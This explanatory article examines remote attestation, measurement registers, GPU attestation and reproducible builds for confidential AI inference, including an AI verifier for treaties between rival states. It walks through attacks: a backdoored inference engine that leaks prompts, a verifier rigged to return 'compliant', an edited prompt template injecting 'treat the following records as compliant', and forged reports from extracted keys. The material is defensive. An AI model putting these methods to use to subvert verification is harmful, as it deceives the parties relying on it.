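# Reproducible builds and trusted computing base size in AI inference software stacks

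## What an attestation report proves and what it leaves open

Remote attestation lets a computer prove to someone elsewhere which software it has loaded. A processor computes a short fingerprint of the software, signs it with a key held in the hardware, and returns the signed report to whoever asked. Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent out machines that support some form of this. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper from the security company Pattern Labs and the AI developer Anthropic, applies attestation to inference, the running of a trained AI model on users' requests.

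The fingerprint is a hash, the output of a function that turns data of any length into a short string of fixed length. AMD's server processors use SHA-384, whose output is 48 bytes whether the input is one page of memory or a whole operating system. Changing a single byte of the input changes the hash completely, and nobody knows a practical way to construct two different inputs with the same hash, so two files with equal hashes can be treated as identical. Nobody can tell from the hash alone what the file does when it runs.

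The same processors provide a trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware-isolated area whose memory the machine's operator cannot read or alter by ordinary means. Some TEEs hold a single program, while Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP protect an entire virtual machine, called a confidential VM. The operator still decides when the confidential VM runs and can switch it off at any time, but sees only encrypted memory. AI work also requires protection for the graphics processor (GPU). *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which an encrypted link connects the confidential VM to an NVIDIA GPU running in a confidential mode. The relying party (the state, company or person deciding whether to trust the system) then checks one report about the confidential VM and another about the GPU.

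A measurement is a hash of loaded code, data or configuration, recorded by the hardware or by earlier boot software. A reference value is the measurement that the relying party expects. *RFC 9334*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, is the internet engineers' standard vocabulary for attestation, and it calls whatever compares the two the "Verifier". This Verifier is a small piece of checking software, separate from the AI verifier that appears below. Most of the problems start with the supply of the expected hash, which *RFC 9334* assigns to a separate "Reference Value Provider", typically a manufacturer.

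### What sits inside the trusted part

The trusted computing base (TCB) is all the hardware, firmware and software whose failure could break the security property in question. A TEE makes it smaller by taking out the cloud operator's own software. What remains on an AI inference server is still a tall stack:

- Firmware is the code that starts the machine and its chips before any operating system runs.
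- The operating system, nearly always Linux, shares out memory, files and network connections among programs.
- The GPU driver passes work from the operating system to the graphics processor and manages the processor's memory.
- The CUDA libraries are NVIDIA's collections of ready-made GPU routines, such as matrix multiplication; each routine that runs on the graphics processor is a GPU kernel.
- The inference engine, for example the open-source program vLLM, loads a model, feeds it requests and returns its outputs.
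- The weights are the numbers, often hundreds of billions of them, that the model acquired in training and that determine its answers.

In *Reproducible builds for confidential computing*, a talk at the open-source conference FOSDEM, Poll and Meyer show two diagrams of a similar stack, identical except for the question on each. The first is "What's part of my Trusted Computing Base?" and the second is "Who's part of my Trusted Computing Base?" The second question matters because every layer comes from a supplier, and a relying party who trusts a layer is trusting the people who compiled it.

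### The chain from source code to signed report

Programmers write source code, which people can read. A compiler turns it into a binary, the machine code that a processor executes and that people can read only with great labour. A relying party who wants to know what an attested system will do needs four claims to hold:

1. **Competent people reviewed this source code.** The evidence is their own work, or their word.
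2. **This binary came from that source code.** The evidence is a second compilation that gives the same result, or some substitute for one.
3. **This hash is the hash of that binary.** Anyone who holds the binary and the launch settings can recompute it with public tools.
4. **This hardware loaded software with this hash.** The evidence is the hardware's signature.

The hardware signs only the last of these. The review and the compilation happened earlier, on other machines, and the chip has no record of either. Wilde, Gutfleisch and colleagues (2026) describe much the same chain in *They don't care about this*, in which attestation ties a running service to a binary, inspection establishes trust in the source, and a rebuild has to connect the two. They also found that outsiders could not rebuild 91% of the 115 TEE deployments they examined.

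*AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026), a primer on AMD's confidential VMs, describes AMD's signed attestation report as a file of about one kilobyte. It contains the measurement, the versions of the processor's firmware, some flags (including one that records whether the operator may debug the machine) and 64 bytes that the confidential VM fills in itself. A relying party can send a fresh random number and check that it appears in those 64 bytes, which rules out a replayed old report. Or the confidential VM can put the hash of an encryption key there, which shows that a connection using the key ends inside the attested machine and not somewhere in front of it.

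The relying party then follows a chain of certificates from the chip's key up to AMD's root key, checks the signature, and then reads the report. A valid signature shows only that genuine AMD hardware produced the report. A matching measurement also shows that the machine started from one exact set of bytes. Asad and colleagues write that a measurement is "identity, not behavior", and the hardware will report the hash of a backdoored image as accurately as any other. The report also does not cover a break-in after launch. For closed-source software, it shows that a particular binary is running, but the relying party still has to trust the vendor's claims about what that binary does.

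### An altered binary that passes every check

Suppose a supplier publishes the source code, S, of an inference engine, and independent reviewers read it line by line and find nothing wrong. The supplier then adds twenty lines to a private copy of S that make the engine send the conversation to an outside address whenever a request contains a certain phrase. The supplier compiles the altered copy, obtains a binary with hash h′, and announces h′ as the reference value for the reviewed version.

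A customer now asks for a report. The server loads the altered binary, and the processor computes h′ and signs it. The customer finds that the certificates lead to the manufacturer's root key, the signature is valid, the random number is fresh, debugging is off, and the measurement equals the reference value. All of these results are correct. The only false statement is the supplier's announcement that h′ corresponds to S, which none of the cryptographic checks verify.

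Poll and Meyer built their talk on this attack. They point out that reference values today often come from a third party and that outsiders cannot audit their origin. The check then shows that the bytes are the ones the supplier meant to ship, but not what they contain. SEV-SNP also lets a relying party accept any software launched under an approved signing key without knowing its exact measurement. This saves a lot of bookkeeping, but the relying party accepts in advance whatever the key's holder decides to sign.

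To defend against this, the customer can compile S and compare the result with h′, but the comparison is informative only if the build is reproducible, meaning that anyone who uses the same source, tools and settings gets bit-for-bit identical output. Ordinary compilers and packaging tools put timestamps, folder names and other incidental details into their output. Even an honest supplier's binary would therefore not match the customer's, so a mismatch is not evidence that the supplier cheated.

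A customer could also build and run their own binary instead of using the supplier's. This works well if only that customer needs to trust it, but Poll and Meyer observe that whoever builds the binary becomes the remaining vendor that everyone else has to trust.

All of this can happen even if the supplier is honest. In the attack on the software company SolarWinds, intruders planted a program on the company's build system. *SUNSPOT*, an analysis of that program by the security firm CrowdStrike, found that it checked every second for a build and changed the source code just before the compiler read it. SolarWinds then signed the result and sent it to customers as a normal update, as Krebs on Security (2021) reported. Because the change was made during the build, reviewers would not have found the backdoor in the company's stored source code.

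AI software had two such cases in 2026, both involving litellm, a Python library that lets one program call models from many providers. On March 24 someone uploaded poisoned versions to PyPI, the public store of Python packages. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) noted that version 1.82.8 had no matching release in the project's public code repository. The packages stayed up for about 40 minutes, according to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026). The maintainers then tightened their procedures, but on October 21 their own release pipeline "built, signed and published" another malicious version, according to LiteLLM (2026).

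The March case is the more instructive of the two. Python programs mostly ship as readable source, but that did not close the gap between source and binary, because the package users installed was still a different object from the repository reviewers could read. None of these incidents involved a TEE, and a TEE would not have helped much, because it would have measured the poisoned software accurately, and a reference value taken from the poisoned release would have matched.

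### Two states and one AI verifier

A company worried about what an attestation report leaves open can fall back on contracts, reputation and the courts. The attestation chain is properly tested only when none of those is available.

Suppose two rival states have agreed to limit some kind of AI development and rely on a single AI verifier, meaning an AI model and the software that runs it, to check that both comply. The verifier reads records that each state would never show the other, such as training logs or model code, and returns a verdict. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), a survey written with the United States and China in mind, discusses both a "mutually trusted" AI system that evaluates each side's models and TEEs that run only code both sides have approved.

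Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, points out that using a program instead of a human inspector helps protect secrets, because a program can be written to report only its verdict, while a person remembers what he or she has seen. The tests may also need to be kept secret. A test of what a model knows about biological weapons itself contains dangerous knowledge, and a state that has seen the questions in advance can prepare its models to pass.

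Each state needs to know that the AI verifier judges honestly and that it leaks nothing. Twenty extra lines of code can defeat either requirement, for example by making the inference engine return "compliant" for any file that carries a hidden mark, or by copying one side's records to the other. The two states also have opposite interests in what those lines might be. Pattern Labs and Anthropic conclude that, for ordinary business partners, the assurance fails if one party owns and controls the build, even when nobody has attacked the build machines, and rival states would probably be at least as strict.

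A vendor's word would not be enough, because AMD, Intel and NVIDIA are American companies and the Chinese government would have to assume that Washington can pressure them. Wilde and colleagues suggest that, for consumer services, a few skilled volunteers could audit and rebuild the software and publish reference values for everyone else. That seems sensible for a messaging app, but here each state would want its own engineers to review the source, build the binary and compute the hash. Harack writes that all parties can inspect code "down to the byte" and prove it correct, which is a fair claim about a short program. Whether it holds for the stack listed above depends on how much code there is and whether the bytes in the machine came from the code that the parties inspected.

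The weights need separate treatment because they have no source code for a reviewer to read. A hash can establish that the AI verifier is running the same weights that both states tested, but even a perfect chain from source to signed report would not show whether a model with those weights judges fairly. Tests have to establish that, and Scher and Thiergart describe the science of such evaluations as still in its early stages.

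### If the signing keys are not sound

Everything that follows assumes that the hardware's signing keys are secure, so that only a genuine chip running the stated firmware can produce a valid report. This is a generous assumption for two rival states, because it requires them to trust the manufacturer's silicon, firmware and handling of the root keys. Asad and colleagues describe this as trading trust in many parties for concentrated trust in one.

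Researchers have extracted the secrets that attestation relies on more than once. In *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, Shen and Qin (2026) used software alone to extract the root secret from AMD's first generation of SEV-SNP processors, which let them forge valid reports for any firmware version. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) used physical access and less than $1,000 of equipment to extract attestation keys from fully updated Intel machines. They also passed NVIDIA's attestation while running GPU work outside any protection. Intel and AMD regard physical attacks as out of scope and tell customers to choose a host they trust, but the host of an AI verifier may well be one of the two states. Harack thinks it might be foolhardy to rely on current confidential computing against a determined great power. The published attacks suggest that an even stronger warning is justified,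 since most came from university groups with small budgets.

Anyone with an extracted key can sign a report that contains the approved hash while the machine runs different software. Even if both states had reviewed every line and rebuilt every binary, the forger could copy the reference value they computed. Their work would still be useful only if they had another way to know what the machine had loaded. For the most sensitive cases, Harack proposes a neutral data center that both sides oversee jointly. Engineers from each state could watch the agreed binary being loaded onto the machine there, and would depend much less on the chip's signature.

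## How the layers of an inference server are measured

So far "the software" has been one file with one hash. A real inference server loads many gigabytes in stages, and the processor's security hardware hashes only the beginning. In a confidential VM with an NVIDIA GPU, the stages run roughly as follows:

1. The host copies boot firmware into the VM's encrypted memory. The usual choice is OVMF, an open-source firmware for virtual machines.
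2. The firmware loads the Linux kernel, which is the core of the operating system, along with the command line (a line of start-up settings) and the initrd (a small bundle of programs that run first).
3. Linux opens a disk image containing the GPU driver, the CUDA libraries, Python and the inference engine.
4. The driver starts the GPU, and a program in the confidential VM requests the GPU's signed report and checks it.
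5. The inference engine reads the weights, compiles some GPU kernels and begins to accept requests.

From the second stage on, a component usually goes unhashed unless earlier software hashes it. That software can record the component's hash in a register before running it, or refuse to load the component unless its hash matches one already on record.

### How one register records many components

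A measurement register holds a single hash, and software can change it in only one way, by extending it:

`R := H(R || H(component))`

Here H is the hash function and || joins two strings end to end. Intel (2025) gives this rule for TDX with SHA-384, so each update joins the register's 48 bytes to the component's 48-byte hash and hashes the result to 48 bytes. The register starts at zero. After three components A, B and C, it holds H(H(H(0 || H(A)) || H(B)) || H(C)).

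As a toy example, suppose that H is the remainder after division by 97, and that the boot loader, the Linux kernel and the initrd hash to 41, 17 and 68. Joining the initial value 00 and 41 gives 0041, which leaves a remainder of 41. Joining 41 and 17 gives 4117, which leaves 43. Joining 43 and 68 gives 4368, which leaves 3, the value the relying party expects.

| What the machine loads | After first | After second | After third |
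|---|---|---|---|
| The approved files in order (41, 17, 68) | 41 | 43 | 3 |
| The last two in the wrong order (41, 68, 17) | 41 | 94 | 8 |
| A Linux kernel with one byte changed (41, 52, 68) | 41 | 78 | 11 |

With remainders, an attacker could undo the change to the register. A fourth component that hashes to 67 would bring the register from 11 back to 3, since 1167 leaves a remainder of 3. SHA-384 prevents this in practice, so malicious software can add entries after its own but cannot remove the record that it was loaded.

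This works only if a component that has already been measured hashes each new component before it runs. A malicious Linux kernel that started without being measured could extend the register with the hashes of all the approved files and produce the expected value. The final value doesn't show which component differed, so firmware also keeps a log of the individual hashes. The relying party replays the log to check that it produces the signed value. The log needs no protection, because a false log would produce a different value.

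### Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP

TDX has one register, MRTD, for the VM's initial state and four for everything later. The TDX Module, Intel software that runs in a protected mode of the processor, computes MRTD while the host assembles the VM. Each time the host adds a page of memory, the module hashes the page's address, and a separate call hashes the contents in 256-byte chunks. A final call completes the calculation, and the host can add nothing to it afterward. Intel lets the host skip hashing the contents of pages that the VM will wipe anyway, but skipping a page that the approved build includes produces a different MRTD.

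With OVMF, the host puts in essentially just the firmware at this stage. QEMU, a widely used open-source program for running virtual machines, has to copy it into private memory before the VM boots. The rest goes into the four runtime registers, RTMR0 to RTMR3. By convention, RTMR0 takes the firmware's settings, RTMR1 the boot loader, and RTMR2 the Linux kernel, initrd and command line, with room for applications. RTMR3 is left free for special uses. Since version 6.16, the Linux kernel (2025) has let programs access the registers as files. Writing 48 bytes to a runtime register extends it, while MRTD is read-only. A start-up script could hash a model's weights and record the result in a runtime register before the inference engine opens them.

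AMD SEV-SNP has no hardware counterpart to the runtime registers. The host passes the VM's starting memory to AMD's security processor, which encrypts and hashes it. A final command then fixes a single launch measurement before the VM runs its first instruction.

The KVM Forum talk *Securing Linux VM Boot with AMD SEV Measurement* describes an attack that the measurement does not detect. The host starts the approved firmware but gives QEMU a malicious Linux kernel. AMD's hardware measures the firmware, the value matches, and the VM's owner approves the launch. The firmware then loads the malicious kernel from QEMU and runs it. The hardware did not hash the kernel because the kernel was not yet in the VM's memory when it took the measurement.

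QEMU's *AMD Secure Encrypted Virtualization (SEV)* describes an option that places a small table of hashes in the starting memory, covering the Linux kernel, initrd and command line. AMD's hardware hashes the table together with the firmware, and the firmware later rejects any file that does not match its entry. The QEMU source code change *i386/sev* extended the option to SEV-SNP. SEV-SNP hardware hashes whole 4-kilobyte pages, so QEMU fills the page with zeros before writing the table to it.

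The launch measurement covers the Linux kernel only because the OVMF firmware, which is itself measured, checks the kernel against the table of hashes. Only one variant of OVMF does this, and a relying party cannot identify that variant by its hash alone. TDX similarly depends on its firmware to extend the runtime registers with the correct measurements. Reviewers of either system therefore have to read the firmware to know what the other measurements mean.

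AMD's single value has some appeal for software that never changes after launch, because two states would have only one number to agree on and nothing that happens later can alter it. AMD systems can also record later stages, though Edgeless Systems' *Intel TDX* notes that this takes more effort in software. *Remote Attestation*, by the AI company Cohere, documents the company's encrypted model service, whose AMD version adds the registers of a virtual TPM, a software imitation of the security chip in most PCs. These registers follow the same update rule, but they are only as reliable as the program that maintains them, so the launch measurement needs to cover that program too.

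### From a line of text to a whole disk

The GPU driver, the CUDA libraries and the inference engine sit on a disk image of many gigabytes, and hashing all of it at every start would be slow. Linux's dm-verity feature avoids this. A builder divides the image into 4-kilobyte blocks and hashes each one. The builder then groups the hashes into blocks and hashes those, repeating until one root hash remains, and writes that root hash into the kernel command line. Any change to the image changes the root hash, which changes the command line and so the measurement.

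Linux then checks each block as a program reads it. The weights of a model with 70 billion parameters, at two bytes each, take up 140 gigabytes, or about 34 million blocks. With the usual settings, the tree above them has four levels, so Linux can check any block against the root with five hash calculations. If the operator alters the disk but leaves the root hash alone, the attestation report still matches, and Linux returns an error only when a program tries to read the altered block.

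Tinfoil, a service that runs AI models in confidential VMs, uses a chain of such references. The measured command line contains the hash of a configuration file, which contains the root hash of the weights and fixes the versions of the VM image and the program packages. At start-up, the boot software checks the configuration file on disk against the hash in the command line, and Linux then rejects any volume of weights that does not match its root hash. A single signed 48-byte value therefore covers hundreds of gigabytes of weights, although the processor has not hashed any of them directly.

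### The GPU's own report

The GPU has several small control processors with their own firmware, and NVIDIA documents little about how they work together. Gu, Valdez and colleagues reconstructed how they interact on the H100 in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* by adding probes to the open parts of the driver and intercepting calls to the closed parts. Part of the GPU's firmware comes with the driver, which unpacks it inside the confidential VM. A security processor on the GPU checks NVIDIA's signature on this firmware before it can run.

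NVIDIA also burns a unique secret into every GPU at manufacture. The GPU combines this secret with hashes of its firmware to derive the key that signs its attestation reports. The program that checks a report works through these steps:

1. It collects five certificates that connect the signing key to NVIDIA's root key. Three of them, including the root, come from the driver, so the program substitutes its own copy of the root in case someone has tampered with the driver.
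2. It asks an NVIDIA server whether the company has revoked any of the certificates.
3. It requests the report and checks the signature. The report holds 64 measurement records, each with a hash of some component such as a piece of firmware or a configuration, and a separate block that identifies the versions of the driver and of the GPU's boot firmware.
4. It uses the version numbers to download the matching reference files from NVIDIA, and checks NVIDIA's signature on those too.
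5. It compares the measurements with the values the files allow. A single mismatch fails the GPU.

A GPU that passes attestation is a genuine NVIDIA product running firmware versions that NVIDIA has approved. NVIDIA itself vouches for all of this, since it issued the device's identity, wrote the firmware, signed the list of permitted hashes and runs the revocation server. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (Gu, Stephen et al., 2025) points out that a valid signature does not guarantee that firmware is free of vulnerabilities. Most of this firmware is closed source, so for the GPU a relying party gets evidence for only the last two links of the chain from source to signed report and must trust the first two.

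The version numbers in the report also determine which reference file the program fetches. An older release with a known flaw would therefore also pass, unless NVIDIA has withdrawn it or the relying party requires a particular version. Two states that wanted to freeze the release could each keep a copy of the reference files for one version and reject everything else. They would then know that the firmware had not changed since they accepted it, although neither could read it.

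The 64 records do not cover the GPU kernels that do the model's arithmetic. The confidential VM encrypts these kernels and places them in shared memory, where the GPU fetches and decrypts them. A change to the matrix multiplication code in a CUDA library would leave all 64 records the same and show up only in the VM's own measurements. The VM also has full control over the GPU's configuration, so Gu and colleagues conclude that compromising the VM also undermines the GPU's protection.

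The processor's report and the GPU's report therefore have to be linked. At Tinfoil, the boot software in the confidential VM checks the GPU and aborts the start if the check fails. A customer who verifies the processor's report can then rely on the GPU check too, provided that someone has reviewed the boot software that performs it. At Cohere, a program on the customer's side examines evidence from both chips when the server uses AMD processors, but an NVIDIA service compares the GPU measurements.

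### Code and data that arrive after the measurement

The hash of a disk image covers every file in the image. A running inference server also depends on things outside the image, some of which did not exist when the builder made it.

vLLM and PyTorch, the machine-learning library beneath it, generate some of their GPU kernels at run time to suit the model and the chip, and keep them in a cache folder for the next start. The hash of the image therefore covers the compiler but not the machine code it produces. Hashing that code into a runtime register is possible but awkward, because some of these compilers time several variants and keep the fastest, so two starts can produce different hashes even without tampering. It is more practical to compile all the kernels in advance on the same type of GPU, store them in the read-only image, and make the inference engine stop with an error if one is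 missing. If run-time compilation has to stay, the cache should be kept in the VM's encrypted memory, because on an ordinary disk the operator could replace the cached kernels between starts.

Linux can block programs in a given folder from running, but this setting does not block GPU kernels, because Linux treats them as data that a program sends to a device.

Python has the same weakness, because the interpreter reads a script as data. An approved interpreter will run any code it finds in the folders it searches. If a server installs its packages at start-up, the measurement covers the installer but not what it downloads. Such a server could have fetched the poisoned litellm release of March 2026 while its attestation report still matched. Some models also come with Python files that the inference engine runs when it loads the model, and weight files in Python's older "pickle" format can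 execute code as soon as a program opens them. A builder can prevent most of this by installing every package beforehand, removing the installer, making all the searched folders read-only, disabling code supplied with models, and accepting weights only in a format such as safetensors, which holds only numbers and labels.

A single setting in a configuration file can turn on request logging, load a plug-in or point the engine at different weights. So can an environment variable, a named setting that a program inherits when it starts. Tinfoil's method of placing the configuration file's hash in the command line works for anything the builder knows in advance. The software has to treat values that vary from machine to machine, such as a network address, as untrusted input and limit what they can influence.

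Downloaded weights can go on a dm-verity volume, or a program can copy them into the VM's encrypted memory, hash the copy, and compare the result with the approved value. The program has to hash the copy it will use, because if it hashes a file on the operator's disk and then reads the file again, the operator can swap the contents in between. The hash should also cover the small files that accompany the weights, especially the template that turns a request into the text the model receives. In an AI verifier, someone could edit that template to add "treat the following records as compliant" to every request, and the hash of the weights would still match.

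Tinfoil offers customers encrypted, writable volumes that keep data between restarts. It leaves these volumes out of the measurement on the grounds that they contain data, not code, and it does not protect them against an operator who restores an older copy. That distinction holds only if no measured program ever executes anything stored on the volumes, which is hard to be sure of on a server that runs a lot of Python code.

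Nobody can hash the requests to an inference server in advance. For an AI verifier, the requests include records supplied by the state under inspection, which has a strong incentive to look for a bug in the code that reads them.

### What OpenPcc's client checks

*OpenPcc* (2026) presents an open-source prototype that serves the Llama-3 8B model with vLLM, in a TDX VM with one NVIDIA H100. It sets out the client's checks in enough detail for a reader to compare them with the claims the paper makes for the system. Before sending a prompt, the client obtains a token from Intel Trust Authority, an online service that examines the evidence from both chips and signs the result. The client then checks the following:

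- Intel's signature on the token is valid and the token has not expired.
- The status of the platform's security updates is one of three accepted values, among them "OutOfDate".
- The operator cannot debug the VM.
- The GPU is the expected type, with secure boot on and debugging off, and its measurements passed the comparison.
- MRTD has the published value.
- The token contains a hash of the server's public key.

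MRTD is the only item on this list that measures the VM's own software. *OpenPcc* describes it as the digest of the firmware, OVMF, and does not mention any of the four runtime registers. The paper's security analysis nevertheless states that the measurements cover "the firmware, kernel, and application code", and that an operator who ships an image that logs prompts will fail the check.

The listed checks do not support that. Suppose the operator adds the twenty malicious lines from the earlier example to vLLM on the disk. The firmware is unchanged, so MRTD is too. The processor, the GPU and the debugging settings still meet the client's requirements. The altered server generates its own key pair at start-up and gets its public key included in the token, as the unaltered server would. All the checks pass, and the client sends its prompt to a server that copies it elsewhere.

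MRTD could in principle also cover the Linux kernel, because Intel's rules let a host place the kernel in the starting memory beside a small firmware. *OpenPcc* gives no sign of doing this and boots an ordinary Debian Linux image. The runtime registers are more likely to cover software beyond the firmware, since QEMU's copy of the OVMF documentation lists support for them and Intel's report always includes them. But the client would have to compare them with expected values. The paper's design section mentions "measurement values" in the plural, so the released code may check more than the paper lists.

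Comparing the registers would still not be enough, because on an ordinary Debian system they would cover the Linux kernel, the initrd and the command line, while vLLM sits on a disk whose hash none of these contains. The prototype would also need a read-only image with its root hash in the command line. Other promises also depend on measuring the image. *OpenPcc* states that the image has no remote login and no shell, which a client can confirm only with such a measurement.

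More complete checks are feasible. Cohere includes MRTD and all four runtime registers in its TDX attestation results and publishes the expected measurements as signed releases. For OpenPcc, the obstacle is supplying the expected values. *OpenPcc* acknowledges that the system's Debian image does not meet its own requirement for a reproducible build, although the paper's comparison of services gives the system full marks for reproducibility. It adds that tools exist for the separate layers, but that nobody has yet combined them at production scale into one build whose final TDX measurement is the same for everyone who repeats it.

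## How a build is made reproducible

In *Reproducible Builds*, Lamb and Zacchiroli (2021) give two kinds of reasons why untampered builds of the same source produce different files. Some differences come from the build environment, such as when a tool writes the current time or the name of its working folder into the output. Others come from random behavior inside the build and would appear even if the same machine repeated it.

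| Cause | How it changes the output | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Timestamps | C's `__DATE__` macro inserts the date of compilation, and many documentation tools do the same | Delete the date, or supply a fixed one |
| Build paths | Error messages and debugging data record folders such as /home/anna/engine | Tell the compiler to replace the start of the path (GCC's `-ffile-prefix-map`) |
| File order | File systems list a folder's contents in no fixed order, and the build joins files in the order it receives them | Sort the list first |
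| Archive metadata | ZIP and TAR archives store each file's time, and often its owner | Set one owner and one time for all files |
| Random identifiers | Tools generate a fresh ID, or go through a table in random order | Fix the random seed, or sort before writing |
| Parallelism | Tasks finish in a different order each time | Sort the results before writing them |
| Uninitialized memory | Unused gaps in a data structure keep whatever was in memory before | Fill the gaps with zeros |
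| Unpinned dependencies | "The latest version" of a library changes from week to week | Name every input by its hash |

Timestamps are by far the most common cause of unreproducible builds. Most fixes take only a line or two of code, but finding where to put them is hard. *Does Functional Package Management Enable Reproducible Builds at Scale?* (2025) describes an automated search of unreproducible packages for four signs of the cause, including dates and machine names. The search could explain only 19.7% of the packages examined.

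Differences between builds occasionally reveal a security hole. Lamb and Zacchiroli describe two builds of GBrowse, a genome viewer, that differed in one long number in a configuration file. The number was a login secret that the build generated at random, so everyone who installed the same built package shared it. Digital signatures are a harder problem because nobody can recreate a signed file without the private key. The usual solution is to keep the signature in a separate file and compare everything else.

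### One date, two measurements

Suppose that an engineer in Washington and another in Beijing compile the source of an inference engine at the same moment. The source contains this line of C:

`puts("Engine 1.0, built " __DATE__);`

The compiler replaces `__DATE__` with the local date. If the same source is compiled at the same moment in Washington, where it is 8 p.m. on December 4, and in Beijing, where it is 9 a.m. on December 5, one binary contains "Dec  4 2026" and the other "Dec  5 2026". If everything else is the same, the two files differ in a single byte.

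The toy hash from the previous section, which takes the remainder after division by 97, shows how that byte affects the measurement. Suppose the compiled engine is the number 17dd68, where dd is the day of the month. After the approved boot files, the register holds 3. A start-up script then hashes the engine and extends the register with the result.

| Build | Compiled engine | Hash of engine | Register afterward |
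|---|---|---|---|
| Washington, local date | 170468 | 39 | 48 |
| Beijing, local date | 170568 | 42 | 51 |
| Either city, date fixed at December 1 | 170168 | 30 | 39 |

For the last row, both engineers set `SOURCE_DATE_EPOCH`, an environment variable that the Reproducible Builds project proposed as a common way to give build tools a date. Its value, in seconds since the start of 1970, is normally the time of the last change to the source. If that change was made at midnight UTC on December 1, 2026, the value is 1796083200, and a compiler that supports the variable writes "Dec  1 2026" in both cities.

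Deleting the date from the message would be better still. Lamb and Zacchiroli point out that a build date is of little use, since it doesn't identify the source version and anyone can compile old source later.

Before the fix, a supplier who had slipped twenty malicious lines into the engine could have blamed the mismatch on the clock. After the fix, the clock can no longer explain a value other than 39.

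### What the relying party does

AWS's *Establishing verifiable security* works through the whole procedure for a cryptographic library that runs in a Nitro Enclave, Amazon's own kind of TEE. The steps carry over to other software:

1. Fetch the exact source, and fetch every library, tool and base image by hash.
2. Build in a fresh container or virtual machine with no network connection, so that nothing unlisted can enter.
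3. Hash the output and compare it with the supplier's hash.
4. If the hashes differ, find out where the files differ.
5. Package the output in the form the hardware loads, calculate the expected measurement, and compare that with the attestation report.

The first step, pinning every build input, is easy to get slightly wrong. AWS tells readers to pin everything, "including the compiler itself", and its recipe pins the base image by hash. But the recipe installs the compiler through a fixed version of Ubuntu's build-essential package, which contains no compiler and only requires one that is recent enough. Two people who follow the recipe a year apart can therefore get different versions of GCC. The recipe also needs network access to download the compiler.

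The usual tool for the fourth step is diffoscope, which unpacks nested archives, translates binary formats into readable text, and shows the two versions side by side. Lamb and Zacchiroli give the example of a documentation package in which diffoscope traced the mismatch to one generated file. The file had the same entries in both builds but in a different order, which pointed to a missing sort. A person still has to judge whether a difference is harmless. Two parties who distrust each other would argue about that judgment, so it is much simpler to require identical bytes.

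*They don't care about this*, a study of TEE deployments, distinguishes this bit-by-bit standard from semantic reproducibility, which accepts two files that differ but do the same thing. A lot of software meets only the looser standard. The Reproducible Builds project's July report (2026) summarizes a study of 12,180 popular Python releases in which two automated rebuilding tools matched only 15.4% and 19.1% of the published packages byte for byte. A comparison program that ignored harmless differences accepted 60.2% and 78.9% of the rebuilds that started from equivalent source. Semantic reproducibility helps attestation only indirectly, because the hardware hashes bytes. Two parties could agree to install such a rebuild in place of the published package, but they would then have to trust the comparison program to classify differences correctly as harmless.

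Old builds also stop working. The July report covers a second study, of F-Droid, a store for open-source Android apps that checks reproducibility when it publishes. Researchers tried to rebuild 18,904 app versions that had passed. Of these, 83% still built, and 94% of those still matched exactly. Missing dependencies caused 76% of the build failures, because libraries had been taken offline. If two states agree on a frozen release, which neither may change without a new review, each should therefore archive every input, including the compiler, on the day they accept the release.

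A build that is reproducible today may also have a hidden input. Reproducible Builds (2026) reported in May that an Arch Linux rebuilding service had marked the search tool grep as reproducible, but someone who rebuilt it later got a different file. The build downloaded translations from a server, and the translations had changed. Blocking network access during the build would have exposed the problem from the start.

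### What the build tools pin

*Building a Secure Software Supply Chain with GNU Guix* (2022) explains that the package managers Nix and Guix treat a build as a mathematical function, in which the same inputs should always give the same result. Each package has a recipe that names its inputs, and the package manager runs the recipe in isolation from the rest of the machine. Guix has a command that rebuilds a package and reports any difference, and another that compares a local binary with copies from several servers.

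StageX is a Linux distribution made for reproducible container images. One of its main sponsors is Turnkey, a company that runs cryptographic software in enclaves. *Remote attestations are useless without reproducible builds*, by Turnkey's Brousseau, describes how the company uses StageX. Bazel, which originated at Google, builds large codebases in many languages, and Yocto builds complete Linux images for devices.

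| Tool | What it pins | Where the first compiler comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Nix | Every input of every package, by hash | Traditionally a ready-made bundle from an earlier Nix build, GCC included |
| Guix | The same, with one commit fixing the whole collection of recipes | A seed of a few hundred bytes |
| Bazel | The inputs that a project's build files declare, with hashes for downloads if the project supplies them | By default, the C compiler already on the machine |
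| Yocto | The source of each component, by commit or checksum | The machine's own compiler, which builds a new one from source |
| StageX | Container images, by hash, with signatures from several people | A seed of 387 bytes |

Bazel's default is the weakest of these options for two parties who distrust each other, because a compiler that is installed on one party's machine but not declared in the build can change the result. A project can pin a downloaded compiler instead, but both parties then rely on a binary that someone else compiled.

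Pinning inputs does not remove random behavior from a build. *Nix* (2026) lists parallelism and the order of data structures among the remaining causes. Nix itself adds another by setting an environment variable to the number of processor cores. Some packages copy all their environment variables into their output, so a laptop and a server with different core counts produce different files from identical inputs.

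### The compiler belongs to the trusted computing base

A compiler generates the machine code that runs on the inference server, even if the compiler itself never runs there. In his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Unix co-creator Ken Thompson showed that a compromised compiler can insert a backdoor into the programs it compiles. Karger and Schell had raised a similar possibility ten years earlier in a security evaluation of the Multics operating system.

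In Thompson's attack, someone alters a compiler so that it adds a secret password whenever it compiles the login program. Anyone who read the compiler's source would notice, so the attacker makes a second alteration, which adds both alterations to the result whenever the compiler compiles its own source. The attacker compiles this version once, installs the binary, and restores the clean source. The source of both programs is now clean, but every compiler built with that binary still inserts the password into the login program.

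*Reproducible Builds and Insights from an Independent Verifier for Arch Linux* (2025) points out that rebuilding does not expose a corrupted compiler if all the independent builders use it, because they will get the same malicious binary and their hashes will agree. An attacker can also compromise a tool other than the compiler. *Trusting-Trust Attack against an Entire Linux Distribution through Binary Manipulation* (2026) describes an implant hidden in strip, a small utility that removes debugging data from finished programs. One tampered starting binary was enough for the implant to reappear in later copies of strip built from unmodified source. The trusted computing base therefore includes every tool that touches the output.

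#### Diverse double-compiling

David A. Wheeler's remedy uses a second, independently written compiler. Take GCC as the compiler under suspicion and Clang as the second one:

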